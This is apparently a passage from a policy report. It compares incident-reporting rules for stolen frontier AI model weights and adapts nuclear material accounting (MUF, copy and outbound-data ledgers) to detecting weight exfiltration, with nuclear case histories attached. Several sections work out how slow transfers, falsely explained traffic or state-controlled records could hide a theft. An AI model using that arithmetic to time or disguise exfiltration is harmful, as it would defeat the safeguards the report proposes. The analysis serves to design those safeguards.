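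Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets a shorter deadline but offers less protection. It uses California's definition of an incident without the injury condition, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts, as does unauthorised removal or alteration. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

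A report under this bill must give only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it is connected with the developer's internal use of a model. It goes to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must limit access to staff who need it. The bill does not bar the government from using the report against the developer, and state attorneys general may sign up to receive copies. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially, so an engineer who doubts the company's account could submit a different one.

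The two bills define weights differently, which would matter if a thief took only part of a file. The AI Incident Reporting Act defines weights as parameters or other artifacts "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use" of a model. Half a file might not meet that definition, although the bill's clause on attempted theft would probably cover the incident. The FRONTIER Act treats every trained parameter of a frontier model as a weight, so a partial copy should count.

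| Rule | When it covers weights | Deadline | Recipient | Protection for the reporter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Unauthorised access or removal that results in death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority such as the police if urgent | Report exempt from public-records requests | In force since January 2026 |
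| New York, RAISE Act as passed | Theft, release or unauthorised access that shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | State attorney general and homeland security division | No bar on use against the developer | Amended before it took effect |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same injury condition as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No bar on use against the developer | Takes effect in January 2027 |
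| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including removal of weights | 5 days | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Officials must keep reports confidential | Voluntary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Access, theft, credible attempt, or evidence of removal | 7 days; sooner if there is imminent or continuing danger | Secretary of Commerce | No use as evidence or for enforcement, with exceptions | House bill, text of June 2026 |
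| FRONTIER Act | Any unauthorised access, removal or alteration | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Under Secretary of Commerce; law enforcement if urgent | Restricted access to reports | House bill, text of July 2026 |

Suppose an intruder copies a frontier model on 1 March, the developer discovers the theft on 10 March, and nobody has been hurt. The developer would not have to report the theft to California or New York. If it had signed the European code, it would have to report by 15 March. Of the two bills, the FRONTIER Act would require a report by 13 March, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require one by 17 March if the Secretary had designated the model under that act.

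If both bills failed, the two state rules would stand. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would override them, because it bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over incident reporting, and it counts theft of weights as an incident. The United States would then have a single national rule that is stricter about theft than either state's, and a single office that could send reports to an international agency.

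### Checking a company's claim

The FRONTIER Act penalises false statements in several kinds of document, including the reports that developers publish when releasing a model, large developers' disclosure statements and very large developers' responses to outside assessments. None of these provisions mentions incident reports. A company that falsely reported a theft would still risk prosecution, because general federal law makes it a crime to lie to a government agency.

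The bill also lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment of a very large developer after an incident. A very large developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed outside organisation carries out the assessment and can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. This resembles an IAEA special inspection, except that it does not require the developer's agreement. The assessors' job is to judge whether the developer controls its risks adequately, so the order would have to direct them to examine the theft.

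The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Secretary require records and compel testimony to establish whether a developer had met its reporting duty. Investigators could work abroad where the law permits. The Act would protect those who file reports, but investigators could still use a report to prove that it was false, because officials may use reports to enforce the duty.

These powers would let a government check a company's claim, but they are much less useful when the government is the suspect. Commerce officials might discover that their own armed forces had taken a company's weights, but the bills would not require them to tell anyone abroad, and their superiors would have strong reasons to stop them from doing so.

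### A government's own military models

None of these rules expressly requires a government to report a theft of its own military models. The FRONTIER Act applies to an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, a description that fits a defence ministry poorly. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers "any person or entity" that trains or substantially modifies a covered model. Read literally, that could include a military unit that fine-tunes one. But US courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government, and the Commerce Department seems very unlikely to fine the Pentagon.

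The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a state such as California has little power to impose duties on federal forces.

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer postpone its public report on a model that it deploys confidentially for national security reasons, provided it sends the report to the Under Secretary. The developer's duty to report thefts has no such exception. If an intruder stole the model's weights from a military server, the developer would apparently have to report the theft once it knew. But the military would know first, and the bill does not require it to tell the developer.

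The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This does not directly limit the theft clause, which does not mention catastrophic risk. It is unclear how the clause would apply if a US agency lawfully took weights without the company's consent. The company might regard the access as unauthorised and report it as theft, while the agency could reply that the law had authorised it. Under the treaty assumed here, the same taking could be diversion, and the company's honest report of theft might help the government disguise it.

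The FRONTIER Act would at least keep a fine-tuned military version within the definition of a frontier model, because it adds the computing used in later modification to that used in the original training. A treaty that did the same would avoid the fine-tuning gap described earlier.

### Telling other governments

Neither House bill requires the United States to inform another country. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Secretary share reports with other US agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, and does not mention foreign governments. The FRONTIER Act provides for an annual report to Congress and the president, in which the Under Secretary must combine and anonymise the incidents and omit anything that would compromise national security. The European code goes slightly further, because a provider may have to inform national authorities as well as the AI Office. But those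 authorities all belong to the EU's own system, and the notice comes from the provider, not from a government.

If the United States joined a treaty with a reporting duty, it would probably need a law allowing the Commerce Department to pass company reports to the agency. The law would also have to settle whether the protection for those who report applied to the copy sent abroad. A developer might worry more about foreign officials reading how an intruder defeated its security than about a fine at home.

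The deadlines would also add up. Suppose the treaty gave each state 72 hours from learning of a theft, as the IAEA's template in effect does for nuclear losses. With the seven days allowed by the AI Incident Reporting Act, the agency might not hear until ten days after the developer discovered the theft. The FRONTIER Act's deadline would reduce that to six days. If a hosting company had first taken nine days to warn the developer, as Fireworks did with Notion, the totals would be nineteen and fifteen days. A thief needs only hours to move the file to another country, so the treaty should set one deadline for the whole chain, starting when anyone who officially holds the weights discovers the breach.

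### What the draft treaties leave out

The treaty drafts do not fill this gap. None of the fifteen articles in the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a party to report stolen weights. The 2023 proposal for a global compute cap includes emergency plans, new channels of communication between governments and protection for whistleblowers. Any of these could help after a theft, but the proposal's main obligation is the cap on computing. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence.

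Treaty drafters could borrow some wording from the bills. The phrase "unauthorized access" in the FRONTIER Act would cover an intruder who reached the weights even if nobody could show that a copy had been taken. The AI Incident Reporting Act has a clause on credible attempts, which would let the agency warn other holders of weights while a campaign of attacks was still under way.

The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders contains a usable definition of a derived model. When the Secretary of Commerce suspends a dangerous model, the order also covers versions made by fine-tuning it, compressing its weights, removing some of them or merging it with another model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. A register of weights would have to leave out models trained only on outputs. The order binds the developer and anyone who knowingly works with the developer, so it would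 not stop an independent thief, but states could still use the list of alterations to decide which models to declare.

Neither bill specifically addresses unexplained copies. If an inspector finds a sixth copy where the register lists five, the developer may have no reason to believe that anybody broke in. The FRONTIER Act would then require no report, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require one only if the copy was evidence that weights had left the developer's control. The bills also don't require developers to count their copies, so a developer might never notice the sixth.

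## Accounting theory: missing kilograms and unexplained copies

Nuclear reporting rules depend on bookkeeping that AI developers don't do. Developers could not simply adopt it, because it detects theft by finding shortages, and copying a model's weights causes none. Other parts of nuclear accounting, such as exact lists of items and checks on what leaves a site, would carry over better.

### The balance equation

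At each stocktaking, the operator does one calculation for every material balance area:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book figure, or what ought to be there. The closing stock is what staff actually measure.

A hypothetical plant extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. It starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives another 7,000 kg in spent fuel and ships out 6,990 kg. The books therefore show 130 kg. Staff measure 122 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

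The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives larger significant quantities for the isotope uranium-235: 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing. The plutonium figure may still be too high. The Department of Energy had stated that 4 kg could hypothetically be enough for one device, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995), a study for the US Congress.

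The IAEA also has to find a loss in time. IAEA (2002), an earlier edition of the glossary, gives these goals for detecting a sudden removal of one significant quantity:

- one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium
- three months for the same materials inside irradiated fuel
- one year for material that needs enrichment or time in a reactor first.

The goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb components if it had everything else ready. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. It may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material. Since most plants take full stock only about once a year, inspectors make interim checks to meet the shorter goals.

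### How large a loss has to be

A MUF of 8 kg could mean that somebody has taken enough plutonium for a bomb, or it could come from measurement error and powder that has stuck to equipment or collected in cracks. To judge the figure, accountants need to know how much MUF measurement error alone would produce. They express this as a standard deviation called sigma MUF. If sigma MUF is 70 kg and no material is missing, the MUF will be between −70 and +70 kg about two-thirds of the time.

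Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to accounting software, shows how to calculate it. Some errors are random and differ between measurements, while others are systematic, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument. The accountant squares the error in each flow and each stock, adds the squares and takes the square root. (If the same instrument measures both stocks, its systematic error partly cancels, and the formula includes a correction for this.)

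Suppose the invented plant measures everything that enters or leaves with an error of 0.7 percent, or about 49 kg each way. Its stock is harder to measure, with an error of 5 percent, but the stock is small, so the error is only 6 kg at each end of the year. The combined uncertainty is the square root of 49² + 49² + 6² + 6², or about 70 kg, nearly all of it from the flows. This is 1 percent of the year's throughput, the same figure the IAEA expects at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

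To limit false alarms to 5 percent of years with no loss, the alarm threshold for MUF must be 1.645 times sigma MUF, or 115 kg. But a true loss of exactly 115 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss must be larger by another 1.645 times sigma MUF. That brings it to 3.29 × 70 kg, or about 230 kg, enough for almost 29 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

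| Plutonium lost during the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 31% |
| 115 kg | 50% |
| 230 kg | 95% |

At this plant, losing one bomb's worth of plutonium raises the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to 6 percent, so the annual balance is almost useless for detecting such a loss.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. An alarm set at 8 kg would go off in about 45 percent of years when no material was lost, and it would still miss half of all 8 kg losses. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore the alarm system or even switch it off.

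### Miller's criticism of large plants

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a research group in Washington. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes the argument and asks whether it still held fifteen years later. Miller considered a plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With a 1 percent error and annual stocktaking, the formula gives 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

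The alarm threshold is about 123 kg, and a loss of twice that, 246 kg, would trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time. Lyman is therefore slightly wrong to say that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could conclude with 95 percent certainty that it had happened. The correction does little to weaken Miller's case, because 123 kg is still enough for fifteen bombs.

Measurement error grows with throughput, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same. With a 1 percent error, a plant could reliably detect the loss of 8 kg only if it handled less than about 243 kg of plutonium a year, and the hypothetical plant handles almost thirty times that amount.

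Miller suggested measuring the main process more accurately, measuring plutonium in waste more accurately, and doing weekly balances. Lyman found little progress on the first, based mainly on the IAEA's expected error, which was still 1 percent in 2001 and is the same in the 2022 edition of the glossary. But the IAEA set its expected error values in the 1970s from experience at operating plants, as a standard that plants should be able to meet, so they could have stayed the same even if instruments had improved. Lyman gives better evidence on waste, reporting that newer neutron counters worked well on pure material but much less well on the contaminated mixtures found in waste.

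Weekly balances would help detect a sudden theft. The invented plant handles about 135 kg a week, and 1 percent of that is 1.35 kg. Multiplying by 3.29 gives 4.4 kg, so a loss of 8 kg in one week would probably show if staff could measure the stock inside the plant accurately. That is difficult because a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so staff would have to estimate much of the plutonium while it was still moving through the pipes.

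Weekly balances are much less useful for detecting a slow theft. Sandia National Laboratories summarise work by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech, who found that the best test for a loss spread over a fixed period is one balance covering the whole period. Adding intermediate balances does not improve the chance of detection and may reduce it. The same is true of dividing a plant into smaller areas, although smaller areas and shorter periods do help investigators work out where and when a loss occurred. According to Lyman, Miller expected weekly balances to improve the detection of slow diversion as well, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

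### How the IAEA has responded

The IAEA has responded to the problem mainly by changing its targets and methods, though much of this history comes from its critics. Lyman says the agency accepted that it could not meet its detection goal at large plants, as do Kuperman and colleagues. It adopted a looser goal, the accountancy verification goal, based on what existing instruments could detect. Lyman found that this goal had disappeared from the IAEA's revised criteria by 1991. Some people saw the change as a return to stricter standards, but Lyman suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number.

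The IAEA has also come to rely more on seals and cameras. A seal on a tank of plutonium solution can show that someone has opened the tank, however large the measurement error. Kuperman and colleagues accept that this is useful but point out that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for inspectors to seal or film them all.

A later change, called integrated safeguards, applies to states where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA may relax some checks at declared plants in these states, on the grounds that a state diverting material would need a secret plant to process it, and that inspectors would find the plant. Kuperman and colleagues object that inspectors might miss a secret plant, or that the state might send the material abroad. Even so, accounting and its verification in the field will remain at the core of safeguards, according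 to IAEA (2014), a document on how the agency plans safeguards for each state.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives the best answer to Miller. It argues that critics wrongly treat measurement error as an amount a state can safely steal. If sigma MUF is 80 kg and a state takes 80 kg, measurement error might hide the loss, but it could equally make the shortage look like 160 kg. The state cannot know in advance which will happen. Even a 10 percent chance of detection may deter the state, because it can then be no more than 90 percent sure of getting away with the theft.

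This argument holds for a state that wants ten bombs a year, but not for one that wants a single bomb. At the invented plant, a state taking the 80 kg needed for ten bombs would have a 31 percent chance of setting off the alarm, which most governments would probably find too risky. A state taking 8 kg, enough for one bomb, would have only a 6 percent chance, compared with 5 percent for an honest state.

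### Items that staff can count

Some nuclear sites avoid measurement error by counting items instead of weighing material. A power reactor, for example, holds its fuel in numbered assemblies. The IAEA calls such sites item areas and says their material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. If the books list sixty assemblies and staff find fifty-nine, either somebody has made a mistake or an assembly is missing, and the operator has to find out which.

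A count can be correct even when material is missing. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing a real assembly with a dummy and borrowing material from another site while inspectors are present. Inspectors therefore also use seals and test some of the items.

Model weights are more like fuel assemblies than plutonium powder, because a copy is either in a particular place or not. Inspectors can check that a copy is genuine by calculating its hash, a short code that would be different for an altered or dummy file.

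### Why the equation fails for weights

When applied to copies of a model, the equation can miss a theft. A site starts the month with five authorised copies, makes two more and deletes one. The books show six and staff find six, so the MUF is zero. If an intruder also copied the complete model during the month and took the copy away, staff would still find six and the MUF would still be zero.

Nobody recorded the addition when the intruder made the copy or the removal when the copy left, and the two cancel out in the equation. More accurate counting would not help, because the count is already exact.

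The closest nuclear equivalent is secret production. An operator could put undeclared uranium into a reactor, let it turn partly into plutonium and take it out again. The accounts would still balance because all the declared fuel would be where it belonged. To detect this, inspectors have to check how the reactor is built and run, using its design, operating records and their own cameras.

An agency monitoring weights would also have to track copying and outbound data. It could use a separate ledger for each. No treaty requires these ledgers, and both are hypothetical adaptations of nuclear bookkeeping.

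### The copy ledger

For each authorised copy of a declared model, the copy ledger would record:

- the model, its version and its hash
- the site and the storage system
- the holder, and the person who approved the copy
- the earlier copy from which staff made it
- the date of deletion, and who witnessed it.

Like the register, the ledger would have to cover late checkpoints, and also backups and fine-tuned versions.

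Recording every copy would be impossible, because a company that serves a model to customers loads the weights onto many chips and may start or stop copies every few minutes. In nuclear accounting, the rules for drawing balance areas let the IAEA combine several areas into one, use barriers to simplify the measurements, and draw a special area around a commercially sensitive process. An AI company could likewise treat a whole computing cluster as one area. It would record each copy that entered or left the cluster, but not those that started or stopped inside it.

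When a copy moved between sites, the sender and the receiver would each record the transfer, and the agency would compare the two records, as the IAEA already does with shipments of nuclear material. If the receiver had no matching record, the agency would have a specific file and date to ask about.

The ledger would be good at revealing a stray copy that was still on site. If the books listed six copies and an inspector found seven, the MUF would be −1. A nuclear accountant would call this a gain, and the IAEA has a reporting code for unforeseen material that turns up outside a stocktaking. For weights, a gain would be the main warning sign. The treaty could require a report of any difference, because copies, like fuel assemblies, involve no measurement error. Companies would probably file many reports in the first year as they found forgotten backups.

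Deletion would be the weak point in accounting for weights. One way to hide missing nuclear material is to exaggerate how much has officially left the stock. Similarly, a state could record a copy of the weights as deleted but keep it. Inspectors could watch staff destroy a drive, but that would not show whether someone had copied its contents beforehand.

Copies made before the treaty would cause a similar problem. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that even with nuclear material, the IAEA may struggle to verify that a state's declaration is complete. An old copy of a model could sit on a disconnected drive for years without giving inspectors anything to detect, so the first ledger would depend heavily on what the state declared.

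### The outbound-data ledger

A thief would not make an entry in the copy ledger, so the agency would also need a record of what leaves each site. The outbound-data ledger would compare the total amount of data sent with the amount that staff could match to a known purpose, such as answering customers or making an approved backup:

unexplained data = all data sent − data sent for a known purpose

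In another invented example, a model has one trillion weights, each stored at 8 bits, or one byte. The file is therefore 1 terabyte, half the size it would be at the two bytes per weight assumed earlier. The site sends out 20 terabytes a day. If staff cannot explain 1 percent of that, or 0.2 terabytes a day, a complete copy could leave in 5 days without exceeding the unexplained amount. If they cannot explain 0.1 percent, it would take 50 days. Compression would shorten these times.

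The calculation gives the fastest theft that the unexplained data could conceal. It does not show that a theft took place, since even a site with no theft would have some unexplained data every day. The agency would therefore look for an increase over the normal level.

Suppose the unexplained data averages 200 gigabytes a day and varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of 20 gigabytes. Over 30 days, the standard deviation of the total is about 110 gigabytes, and multiplying by 3.29 gives 360 gigabytes. An extra terabyte during the month would almost certainly set off an alarm. Over a year, the same formula gives about 1.26 terabytes, which is more than the size of the model. As with plutonium, a slow loss is harder to detect than a sudden one. The test also needs an average from a period without theft, and the agency might have no way to confirm that there had been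 one.

The data that staff can explain pose a more serious problem. A computer counts bytes exactly, but the explanations for them may be wrong. At the invented site, staff would classify 19.8 terabytes a day as explained, almost twenty copies of the model. If the explanations for about 5 percent of one day's total were false, a complete copy could leave without adding to the unexplained column. The agency would have to check a sample of the explained transfers, much as IAEA inspectors take some of their own measurements.

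Companies would resist such checks because the data would include customers' information and trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors have met the same objection. Kuperman and colleagues describe how inspectors arrived at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004 and found large parts of it behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected proprietary information. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on terms of access later that year. An outbound-data ledger could protect confidential information by recording only the size, destination and purpose of each transfer, but inspectors would then struggle to verify the stated purpose.

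Reducing the amount of data leaving the site would be easier. If a site could send only 100 gigabytes a day, a complete copy of the weights would take 10 days to leave, even if all the traffic were unexplained. If only 1 percent were unexplained, it would take 1,000 days. Kuperman and colleagues describe a similar idea for new nuclear plants, called safeguards by design, in which engineers plan for inspection before they build. Such a low limit might be impractical for a site that already serves millions of users from the same machines that hold the weights.

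### What the ledgers would miss

The outbound-data ledger would cover network connections, but not drives that people carry out. A site would need separate controls on removable storage, such as searches at the exits and a numbered list of drives. These controls would work like item accounting, and they would fail if someone brought in an unlisted drive.

Insiders are a problem for both ledgers, because some of them must have permission to copy files and write entries. Requiring two people to approve each copy would help, unless they were working together. Lyman points out that the IAEA has no formal authority over threats from groups within a state, but argues that accounts good enough for international inspectors also help an operator detect theft by its own staff. The same would probably be true of a copy ledger, so an AI company might want one even if no treaty required it.

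Neither ledger would cover a site that the state had left off the register. A developer's own ledger might also omit machines at a hosting company such as Fireworks AI.

The hardest case is a state that controls the records. It could order a company to omit a copy or to label a transfer as a routine backup. Nuclear inspectors guard against this by taking their own samples and using sealed equipment, but they may still depend on the plant. Lyman complains that the IAEA has to share a laboratory with the operator at Rokkasho, which creates opportunities for tampering. The people who designed the Rokkasho system said that full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator was the most important reason for its success. Lyman replies that such a system is likely to fail with an uncooperative state, which is the kind that matters most.

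An agency could install its own sealed counter on each declared connection. The state could no longer alter the total, but it could still use an undeclared connection or have an official carry a drive to a military site. Explaining every entry in the outbound-data ledger would therefore not rule out diversion, and finding an unexplained terabyte would not prove it.

### What would replace the significant quantity

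A second copy of a model adds little, because anyone who has one copy can make more. One usable copy is therefore the natural replacement for the significant quantity.

Defining "usable" is harder. A limit in terabytes would be easy to apply but wrong whenever someone stored the same model in a smaller file. The IAEA's definition suggests a better approach because it is based on the amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. An equivalent for weights would be the smallest part or version of a declared model for which the agency cannot rule out someone running a model of similar ability. Technical experts would have to estimate this for each type of model and revise the estimate as methods improved. Until they had, it would be safer to require a report for the loss of any part of the file, as the FRONTIER Act would.

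The treaty could also distinguish between models, as the IAEA does between plutonium and low-enriched uranium. It might require an immediate report for the loss of a finished frontier model, but allow more time for the loss of an early checkpoint that still needed months of training.

Nuclear detection times give governments a chance to act before a state has built a bomb. Stolen weights leave them much less time, because a thief with suitable computers can run a finished model as soon as the copy arrives and might fine-tune it within about a week. So the agency might do better to base its deadline on how long the copy takes to leave. At the site with 1 percent unexplained data, that would mean checking the ledger more often than every five days.

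But frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the agency tested each site every day and accepted a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off about 18 alarms a year. With fifty sites, there would be two or three a day. Reducing the rate to 0.1 percent would cut the total to about one every twenty days. In the example above, the smallest amount of extra data that the daily test could detect 95 percent of the time would rise from about 66 to 95 gigabytes, still less than a tenth of the model. The agency could use that stricter setting for its daily test and run a monthly test to look for slower losses.

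## Case histories: nuclear losses that were explained, disputed or concealed

An accounting alarm does not identify the cause of a loss. Investigators tried to find the cause in six well-known nuclear cases, which range from a broken pipe in England to the uranium Iran held before the 2025 attacks on its nuclear sites. Only one of the six cases ended with all the missing material found.

### A leak at Sellafield

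The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield dissolved spent reactor fuel in acid to recover its uranium and plutonium. On 20 April 2005 the operator learned that 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had run onto the floor of a sealed cell. According to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, the liquid had been leaking for at least eight months and contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough plutonium for twenty bombs.

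The first sign of the leak was in the accounts. A reactor's owner calculates how much plutonium its spent fuel contains, but the reprocessing plant can measure it only after staff have dissolved the fuel and run the liquid into an accountancy tank. At THORP the liquid escaped before it reached that tank, so the plant measured less plutonium than its customers had shipped. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* credits these calculations with revealing the problem.

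Material accounting revealed the Sellafield leak slowly. Britain's nuclear inspectorate concluded that the leak began before 28 August 2004. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) puts the possible start in July 2004 and the main break at about 15 January 2005. A small early loss would have looked much like the usual difference between a calculated and a measured amount. Other instruments should have caught the leak sooner, but a level gauge had stuck and, according to the department's bulletin, operators failed to monitor process indicators. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports the inspectorate's finding that staff did not expect a leak at such a new plant.

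A remote camera inspection of the Thorp cell immediately confirmed the leak. The most likely cause was metal fatigue in a pipe, because a suspended tank swayed when its contents were stirred. The investigation led to a prosecution, and Modern Power Systems' *HSE publishes Thorp report* gives the penalty as £500,000 in fines plus costs of over £67,000.

Finding the plutonium on the floor explained the loss, since a thief could not also have the same material. A developer that found a stray copy of a model could not rule out theft, because a thief could have another copy.

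### Missing uranium at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made nuclear fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 it could not account for some of the highly enriched uranium intended for a rocket to Mars. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, concluded in 1966 that the plant had received about 200 kg more uranium-235 than it had returned in products. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* puts the total missing between 1957 and 1978 at more than 300 kg.

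Some processing loss was normal, and the commission used NUMEC's own records to calculate how large it could have been. About 200 pounds (91 kg) remained unexplained, which is between three and four significant quantities.

One of the two rival explanations is that the calculation underestimated the process losses and the uranium is still in the ground near the plant. Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago*, suggests that digging up the company's old waste dump may be the only way to find out. Finding 91 kg there would settle the question, but a smaller find would leave both explanations possible.

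The other explanation is that somebody diverted the uranium to Israel's weapons programme. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), both former officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argue in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* that Israel stole it. Their best physical evidence is a set of samples that the CIA took in Israel in 1968, which reportedly pointed to uranium enriched at Portsmouth, Ohio, the plant that supplied NUMEC. Even if that is right, the samples would show where the uranium was enriched, not how it reached Israel. Portsmouth presumably had other customers, and Gilinsky himself has called the evidence circumstantial.

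The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, reviewed the NUMEC affair in 1978 and found that every investigation had "ended with no definitive answer", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). The GAO complained that the CIA and the FBI had refused to give it documents. Its report stayed secret for more than thirty years. Prosecutors never brought charges, and diversion to Israel remains an allegation sixty-one years after the shortage appeared.

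The NUMEC case shows how an honest company could remain under suspicion indefinitely. Because its records did not account for all the uranium, the company had no good way to prove that nobody had stolen the rest. An AI developer with a gap in its outbound-data ledger would have the same difficulty proving that nobody had stolen its model weights.

### A ship that was not lost

On 17 November 1968 the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa with 200 tons of uranium concentrate in 560 drums. The drums were marked "plumbat", a lead compound, which gave the affair its name. A West German company, Asmara Chemie, had bought the uranium, and an Italian paint company, SAICA, was supposed to process it.

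A few days after the *Scheersberg A* sailed, Asmara told SAICA that it had been mysteriously lost. In fact, the ship docked at Iskenderun in Turkey on 2 December, riding high in the water because its cargo was gone. Time's *Uranium* reports that Asmara let SAICA keep a $12,000 advance for equipment.

Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, noticed the loss about two months after the ship sailed, when it routinely asked SAICA whether the uranium had arrived. Euratom had no police powers, so after a few months it asked Western security services for help. Time reports that a West German investigation began in 1969 and stopped abruptly soon afterwards.

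The ship's ownership also looked suspicious. A Liberian company with little more than a postal address had bought it less than two months before the voyage. The company had been formed only in August 1968, about when Asmara completed its contract for the uranium. In 1973 Norwegian police arrested Dan Aerbel, an Israeli agent, over a killing in Lillehammer, and he reportedly told them he had once owned the ship. Israel denied responsibility, and no court or international body established who had taken the uranium.

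The European Commission kept the loss secret for nine years, according to the newspaper account *The secrets of Israel's Bomb coup*. Paul Leventhal, a former counsel to a US Senate committee, disclosed it at a conference in 1977. In July of that year, a British member of parliament asked whether any other material was missing from Community countries (Hansard, 1977).

Of the six cases, this one comes closest to a false claim of theft. Somebody explained missing uranium with an event that had not happened, and the explanation failed because the ship turned up in another port. A false claim about weights would be harder to disprove because there would be no ship to find. But the check that raised the alarm would also work well for weights, because the agency could use the copy ledger to confirm every delivery, preferably within a day.

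### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor, all in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors then took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the equipment.

The samples did not fit this history. They indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same operation.

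Analysts can date a separation because one plutonium isotope decays at a known rate. Half of any quantity of plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so a freshly purified sample has almost none, and from then on it accumulates. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the age in years is approximately:

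age = ln(1 + R) ÷ 0.0485

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 0.0485 is the fraction of plutonium-241 that decays per year. Suppose analysts measured three samples in mid-1992 (these are illustrative numbers, not the IAEA's readings):

| Americium atoms per 100 atoms of plutonium-241 | Age | Date of separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1 year | mid-1991 |
| 10.2 | 2 years | mid-1990 |
| 15.7 | 3 years | mid-1989 |

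If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, every sample should have given roughly the middle reading. However, a mixture of batches gives a misleading average age, and purifying old plutonium again makes it look new. The age of a sample also does not show how much plutonium the operation produced. Model weights do not carry a record of their age in this way, but a developer's dated checkpoints might serve part of the same purpose.

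The IAEA wanted to examine two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste to find out how much plutonium was missing. North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. The IAEA requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993 and showed its Board American satellite photographs of the area. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

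The formal finding came about eleven months after North Korea's declaration. It concerned compliance and did not specify a quantity of plutonium. The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, said the discrepancy could be grams or kilograms. US intelligence agencies estimated that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but inspectors never got the samples that could have tested this. A 1994 agreement with the United States postponed the question, and North Korea exploded its first nuclear device in 2006.

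North Korea's refusal could not protect its account, because the inspectors already had their samples when the dispute began. An agency for AI would likewise need to collect reference data when a state declares a model, because the state might hand over nothing after an accusation.

### Pakistan's account of A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan led the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bombs. From the late 1980s he and his suppliers also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya received a nuclear weapon design as well.

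Foreign governments and IAEA inspectors, rather than Pakistani auditors, forced the matter into the open. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme and let inspectors see what it had bought. IAEA inspectors were meanwhile tracing Iran's centrifuges to the network that had supplied Libya.

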